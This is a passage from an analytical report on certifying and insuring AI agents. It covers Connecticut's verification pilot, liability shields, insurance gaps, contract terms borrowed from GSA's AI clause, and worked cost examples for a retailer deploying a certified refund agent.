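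The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models. Each applicant has to say which harms it will assess, what level of risk it considers acceptable, how it will measure that risk, and how it will keep checking models over time. AI companies take part voluntarily.

A company with a verified model can use the verification as evidence when someone sues it over personal injury or property damage, as long as the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The act creates no immunity, and judges and juries decide how much weight to give the evidence. A company loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The evidence is also inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action.

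The refund agent's vendor would gain little from this. Under the act, verification is admissible "solely" in suits over injury and property damage, so on its face the vendor couldn't use it in suits by the 500 customers whose data leaked or by a retailer that had lost money. This is odd because the pilot is also meant to prevent "data privacy harms", so an IVO could verify that a model protects privacy, yet the company couldn't cite that verification in a privacy suit.

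The act also doesn't fully address changes to a model. It requires IVOs to have procedures to reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and to suspend its verification if necessary, but verification doesn't lapse automatically. If a vendor changes a verified model in March and the model injures someone in April, the court might hear about the verification before anyone has reassessed the model. The injured person's lawyer could point out the change if they knew about it.

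The state may learn less from the pilot than it hopes. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Injury lawsuits often take longer than that, so verification may not have affected any verdict by then.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 but never enacted, would have gone further than Connecticut, where evidence of verification is something for a court to weigh. In its early form, the bill would have given developers a defence that could end a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their AI.

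### Would a shield weaken care?

Supporters of legal benefits for certified companies want to encourage companies to volunteer for certification. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, describes Connecticut's evidence rule as a "meaningful market incentive". A vendor that has followed demanding standards may also fear that a jury will judge it with hindsight, when any failure looks avoidable. A predictable legal benefit could persuade such a vendor to let outsiders examine its product.

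The usual objection to a liability shield is that it gives the vendor less reason to be careful after the inspection. Suppose a vendor could spend $20,000 a year on a safeguard that would prevent $50,000 of harm to other people. The table shows how much the vendor would save in damages by adding the safeguard.

| Situation | Vendor's saving | Does the safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim sues and 80% win | $40,000 | Yes |
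| Evidence of certification lowers that to 60% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Evidence of certification lowers it to 30% | $15,000 | No |
| Certification is a complete shield | $0 | No |
| No certification, but only one victim in ten sues, and 80% of those win | $4,000 | No |

The last row is the best argument for certification. People rarely sue over a $40 refund, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a vendor little reason to prevent such mistakes. A certifier that required the safeguard would protect customers better than the courts do, even if its certificate gave the vendor some legal protection. This works only for safeguards that the certifier thought to require. If the certificate gave the vendor complete legal protection, the vendor would have no legal reason to fix a problem it discovered the day after certification.

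A liability shield could also attract the vendors that expect the most claims. A vendor that expects $100,000 a year in claims would pay far more for a shield than one that expects $1,000. Edelman found that untrustworthy websites were keen to buy privacy seals, and a liability shield would give careless AI vendors an even stronger reason to find a lenient certifier.

Connecticut's approach therefore looks better than a complete defence, because it rewards verification without requiring courts to ignore what the vendor did afterwards. It would be better still if a company could use the evidence only if it showed that the verified version was running when the harm occurred. Connecticut also leaves IVOs open to lawsuits for careless work, whereas the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would shield them from most such claims.

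### What insurance pays for

Insurance can pay before anyone settles who was at fault, but the retailer's existing policies may not cover its agent. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation, so it was already a poor fit for mistaken refunds. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harms from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

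A cyber policy is more likely to cover the data leak, though the insurer might argue that nobody broke into the system, because the retailer's own agent gave the data away. A crime policy might cover money that customers tricked the agent into paying them, but not refunds the agent paid by mistake. The retailer would need to ask its insurer about each case, because a cyber policy alone may not cover them all.

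Specialised policies are starting to fill these gaps. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. Sellers promote such policies for losses such as invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised actions. Liability policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems that the policyholder knew about but didn't disclose, and they pay only up to a limit. If a policy insures the vendor, the retailer may also have to prove its claim against the vendor before the insurer pays.

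Some policies cover decline over time. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were selling cover, developed by the AI assessment company Armilla, that could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from, say, 95% to 85%. This is close to insurance for temporal robustness, but its usefulness depends heavily on how large a drop triggers a payout. If the refund agent's accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, it pays ten times as many wrong refunds, although its accuracy has dropped by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

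The insurer may also refuse to pay for a failure caused by an update to version 4.3 if the policy covers only version 4.2 or requires the vendor to report material changes. The retailer could then lose the benefit of both the certificate and the insurance at once.

### Does certification lower the premium?

Certification evidently helps some vendors get insurance, but whether it makes the insurance cheaper is unclear. In principle the discount could be large. In the earlier market where one agent in five was bad, accepting only agents that had passed the 5,000-conversation test would cut an insurer's expected annual cost per agent from about $30,000 to about $1,700. If insurers gave certified agents only a 5% discount, that would suggest they didn't believe the certificate separated good agents from bad ones.

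A lower price wouldn't prove that certification works, either. Careful vendors may be more likely to seek a certificate, and an insurer that also sells certification may offer a discount to attract customers. To test whether certification works, an insurer would have to compare claims from similar agents with and without certificates. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones led to a claim each year, the insurer would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So few companies hold AIUC-1 certificates that reliable figures are probably some years away.

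### Many losses from one model

An insurer would learn less than it might expect from even 430 policies if all the agents used the same model. Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't have an accident on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. On average, it will pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the agents share one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

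Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could afford to pay $400 million to one company whose agent went wrong, but could not afford to cover a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Certification doesn't remove this risk and may hide it, because a certifier could test all 1,000 agents separately and find each one acceptable without noticing their shared weakness. The insurer can limit its exposure by capping its total payment for one shared fault, but the retailers then bear the rest of the loss. With a cap of $100 million and losses of $1 billion, each retailer would recover 10% of its losses.

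## How enterprises might use a certificate

A retailer that may recover only a tenth of a large loss needs to limit its potential losses before it signs a contract. A certificate can help with several decisions, but each decision depends on a different part of the certified claim and still requires the retailer to do some testing of its own.

| Decision | What to look for in the certificate | What the retailer still has to test |
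|---|---|---|
| Which vendors to consider | The system, the operating envelope and the number of trials | How the agent handles the retailer's own past cases |
| How much authority to give the agent | The failure rate for each kind of failure, and any limit that software enforces | Whether its payment system rejects refunds above the limit, and whether employees catch wrong ones |
| Which contract terms to demand | The events that end the certificate, and the party that answers for losses | Whether the vendor's notices reach someone who can act on them |
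| What to insure | The failure rate and the exact configuration | How large wrong refunds usually are, and what a data leak would cost |
| When to stop the agent | The weekly limit, the period and the events | How quickly employees can switch the agent off and take over its work |

The retailer could ask for the latest quarterly retest of each shortlisted agent, as Zeltser suggests buyers do in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It could then run 500 of last year's disputed refunds through each remaining agent. Five hundred cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, but enough to show whether an agent can handle the retailer's policy.

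AIUC suggests in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that an agent's authority be judged by tracking how much money it can move and how fast, how many sensitive records it can read, and how long people would need to detect, contain and reverse an error. The retailer might require fairly little evidence before letting the agent pay small refunds, and much more before giving it access to full order histories, because nobody can take back a leaked address.

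A right to stop the agent is of little use without a replacement. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, recalls companies whose database supplier stopped developing software for their server platform in 2011. They had contracts but no alternative supplier, and contracts provide compensation only after the damage is done. If the retailer switches off its agent, employees have to handle 2,000 refunds a day. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, enough to occupy 12 to 13 people. A retailer that has let those people go will hesitate to stop the agent even when it should. It can first lower the limit for automatic refunds, which costs less because employees then handle only the larger ones.

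### What the refund agent could cost

Suppose the vendor's certificate is based on 5,000 test conversations with no failures, which support an upper bound of 6 failures in 10,000. Over 900,000 conversations, that allows up to 540 wrong refunds, give or take a few dozen through chance. The retailer would lose $108,000 if each refund were for $200, the most the agent can pay without approval, or $21,600 if they averaged $40, like genuine refunds.

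Whether the purchase makes sense depends on what the retailer gains. The table uses these invented figures:

- The agent saves $90,000 in wages over the 90 days, after the vendor's fee.
- Four refunds in five are for $50 or less and average $25. The rest average $100.
- An employee can check a refund for $1 and misses one wrong refund in ten.
- Insurance costs $15,000 for the period.

| Arrangement | Net gain if wrong refunds are as large as possible | Net gain if they average $40 |
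|---|---|---|
| The agent pays up to $200 alone | −$18,000 | $68,400 |
| The agent pays up to $50 alone, and an employee approves anything larger | $27,000 | $42,100 |
| The agent pays up to $200, and the insurer covers total losses above $25,000 | $50,000 | $53,400 |
| The agent pays up to $200, and the insurer covers each refund above $1,000 | −$33,000 | $53,400 |

Without precautions, the retailer could lose money on the deal even if the agent stays within its certified rate. The $50 limit prevents this by capping losses at $27,000, or 540 wrong refunds of $50 each. But checking the larger refunds costs $36,000 and prevents less than $10,000 of losses if wrong refunds average $40. The retailer's own records of past mistakes therefore matter about as much as the certified rate, which doesn't measure the size of wrong refunds.

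The limit is worth more than the table shows because it also caps losses to attackers, whom the certified rate may not cover. If 1,000 people copy a refund trick in an afternoon, they could take up to $200,000 under the higher limit and $50,000 under the lower one. The payment software has to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order, or the agent could refund $150 in three payments of $50.

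The two insurance rows differ only in the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. With a $1,000 deductible on each refund, the policy never pays, because no refund exceeds $200. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes customers of certified agents as insured through Lloyd's of London. Before relying on an announcement like this, the retailer should ask for the policy itself and check whether it can claim directly, which version of the agent the policy covers, and how the deductible works.

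AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects certified agents to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The retailer can test this by asking an insurer for quotes with and without the certificate. A third quote, with a $50 refund limit, would show whether the insurer values the limit more than the certificate.

A longer test may be the best value. At 10 cents a conversation, 30,000 trials would cost about $3,000, plus the cost of judging them. If the agent made no errors, the possible number of wrong refunds would fall from 540 to 90, and the worst case in the table's first row would change from a loss of $18,000 to a gain of about $69,000. The agent might fail the longer test, but that would also be useful for the retailer to know.

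All these figures assume that the certifier tested the system the retailer will run. Suppose it instead tested the vendor's demonstration version, which had no memory and applied a simple 30-day return policy. The retailer's version remembers customers and has separate rules for gifts, sale items and damaged goods. The certifier has run no trials of that version, so it can't rule out any failure rate. The $108,000 figure no longer applies, and the only limit left is the daily one in the retailer's payment software, which adds up to $9 million over the period. The retailer could run 5,000 conversations on its own set-up for about $500, plus the cost of judging them, and get a figure for the system it will use.

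### Terms to put in the contract

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, has written a standard clause for AI contracts that private buyers could borrow from. It took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's agreements.

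Under the clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the system less accurate. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice gives no advance warning. If an update raised the refund agent's failure rate to 10 in 10,000, the agent would pay about 70 wrong refunds in that week.

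The rules for replacing a model are more useful. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The government can also run its own automated tests on the system as its employees use it. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can suspend use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem.

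For the refund agent, the retailer might ask for something like this:

1. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, tools, memory or safety settings, and will keep the tested version running until the retailer accepts the new one. If another company changes something without warning, the vendor will tell the retailer within one working day of finding out.
2. Within five working days of every retest, the vendor will send the retailer the number of trials and the number of failures of each kind, including for any round the agent failed. The retailer may run its own tests on the live system.
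3. The retailer may stop the agent or lower its limits at any time. It owes no fee for days when it stopped the agent because of a failure or an unapproved change.
4. If the certificate lapses or no longer covers the version in use, the vendor will tell the retailer within one working day and lower the automatic refund limit to $50. If the vendor has no valid certificate after 30 days, the retailer may leave, recover fees it paid in advance and take its records with it.

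The vendor may be unable to keep the promise about old versions if it rents its model. GSA's clause allows for this by requiring the contractor only to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement when another company retires a model. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If reassessment takes four weeks, that leaves about a month to adapt the agent. A 90-day certificate is no use after day 61 if the model is retired then, so the retailer should ask for the model's retirement date before signing.

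Few retailers have the federal government's bargaining power, and even GSA made concessions. According to Will, GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order, which is $22,500 on a $90,000 order. A retailer that can win only one of the four terms should probably choose the right to stop the agent, because it can do so without the vendor's cooperation and without proving fault.

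### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Even with good terms, someone at the retailer has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. AIUC wants the Financial Stability Board to encourage financial institutions to record such decisions about important or high-risk uses in a "deployment-specific assurance conclusion".

The conclusion would address whether the controls on one configured agent suit its use in one institution and work there. It would describe the system, its operating envelope, the evidence, the weaknesses found, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval and the changes that require a new decision. It would also name the person accountable.

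AIUC describes four steps:

1. The team that wants the agent sets out its purpose, risks, controls and test results.
2. People outside that team challenge the risk rating, the tests and the thresholds.
3. Internal auditors check the governance and the controls.
4. An outside assessor joins if the institution lacks the skill, independence or access to judge the evidence, or if the agent has a lot of authority.

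The institution, not the assessor or the vendor, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. AIUC would let institutions use any suitable framework or an equivalent method, so a bank could make that decision without an AIUC-1 certificate.

For the retailer, the result could be as short as this, again with invented findings:

> We approve version 4.2 to pay refunds of up to $50 without an employee. We found no wrong refunds in 5,000 test conversations that used our own policy and records. At the highest failure rate consistent with that result, we could lose $27,000 over 90 days. We did not test gift returns, so the agent will pass them to an employee. The operations director accepts this risk. We will decide again if the vendor changes the model, if we want to raise the limit, or if we find two wrong refunds in a week's sample.

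AIUC has a commercial interest, but the proposal makes AIUC's own certificate less decisive, which counts in the proposal's favour. Getting an independent review is a harder problem. A bank has separate risk and audit departments, while at a retailer the operations director may have chosen the agent, run the tests and written the approval. The retailer could ask its finance department to challenge the decision, since wrong refunds come out of that department's budget.

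### Evidence that buyers want certificates

Most evidence of demand comes from companies with a commercial interest in certification. Fin, which sells a certified agent, calls the certificate a trust signal for procurement teams and others. A partner at Sensiba, which audits against AIUC-1, says enterprises ask their vendors questions "that policies alone cannot settle". The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, recommends it to companies under pressure from customers or procurement teams. Kvist told Goldman that insurance for agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. None of them names a deal that depended on a certificate.

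The certificates are slightly better evidence of demand than the testimonials. At least eight companies have spent money and several weeks getting one, presumably because they expect buyers to care. But Zeltser, who doesn't sell certificates, notes that early adoption can help a vendor frame the conversation about security even if no buyer has asked for a certificate, so vendors may be getting certified ahead of demand.

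No independent survey seems to have asked buyers whether they require agents to be certified, or would pay more for one that is. Sweeney cites a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 22% of 1,303 respondents said their organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Many companies are evidently struggling to expand their use of AI, but the survey doesn't show that certificates would help.

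Public procurement offers little support either. Will, Wiley and Zava describe GSA's requirements in some detail, and none of those requirements mentions an outside certificate. The government reserved the right to do its own testing of the system. American defence procurement has a certification programme for contractors' ordinary cybersecurity, and its second phase would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts. The department suspended the move to that phase on 13 July, according to a Department of War memo (2026).

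Regulated firms have a stronger reason to collect evidence about suppliers, but their duties don't require certificates. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under the Act, a firm that buys computing services from outside remains fully responsible for its legal obligations, and its contracts for critical functions must give it rights of access, inspection and audit. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices, as AIUC summarises them, list certifications alongside audit rights and audits that several institutions share. A certificate could save a bank some work under these rules, but it wouldn't fulfil the bank's duties on its own.

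Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors should confirm that a company doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits. The company should have its own use and settings assessed independently at least once a year. Auditors should also ask how it responds when a provider updates or retrains a model.

### Misuse

The most tempting mistake is to stop monitoring an agent because it has a certificate. Suppose the retailer saves $9,000 over the 90 days by cancelling its daily check of 100 refunds, and an update on day 15 raises the failure rate to 10 in 10,000. With the checks, the agent would pay roughly 20 wrong refunds before an employee noticed one. Without the checks, it could pay about 760 by day 90, which would cost $30,400 at $40 each or $152,000 at $200 each.

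A certificate can also be used to justify a decision already made. If a director has promised the board an agent by March, the certificate may serve mainly to end the discussion. The retailer can guard against this by writing down, before anyone opens the report, which results would lead it to lower the limit, delay the launch or reject the agent. If no result would lead to any of these, the report isn't informing the decision. AIUC makes a related suggestion, that the Financial Stability Board publish at least one case of an institution that restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system because the evidence or controls weren't good enough.

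This kind of cover becomes more dangerous when many buyers rely on the same certifier. AIUC warns that concentration among a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If 20 retailers accept the same certificate and none runs its own tests, a weakness the certifier missed will surprise all of them.

Finally, requiring every vendor to hold a certificate could shut out small ones. Suppose certification costs $50,000 a year and each customer pays $90,000. A vendor with 100 customers would spend less than 1% of its revenue on the certificate, while a vendor with two would spend 28%. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, raised a similar worry about compliance costs in its comments on GSA's draft clause. It asked for a phased introduction and for lighter burdens where the costs could fall disproportionately. The retailer can avoid most of this problem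 by accepting equivalent evidence. If a small vendor has a promising agent but no certificate, the retailer can test the agent on the same 5,000 conversations as its certified rivals and compare the results.
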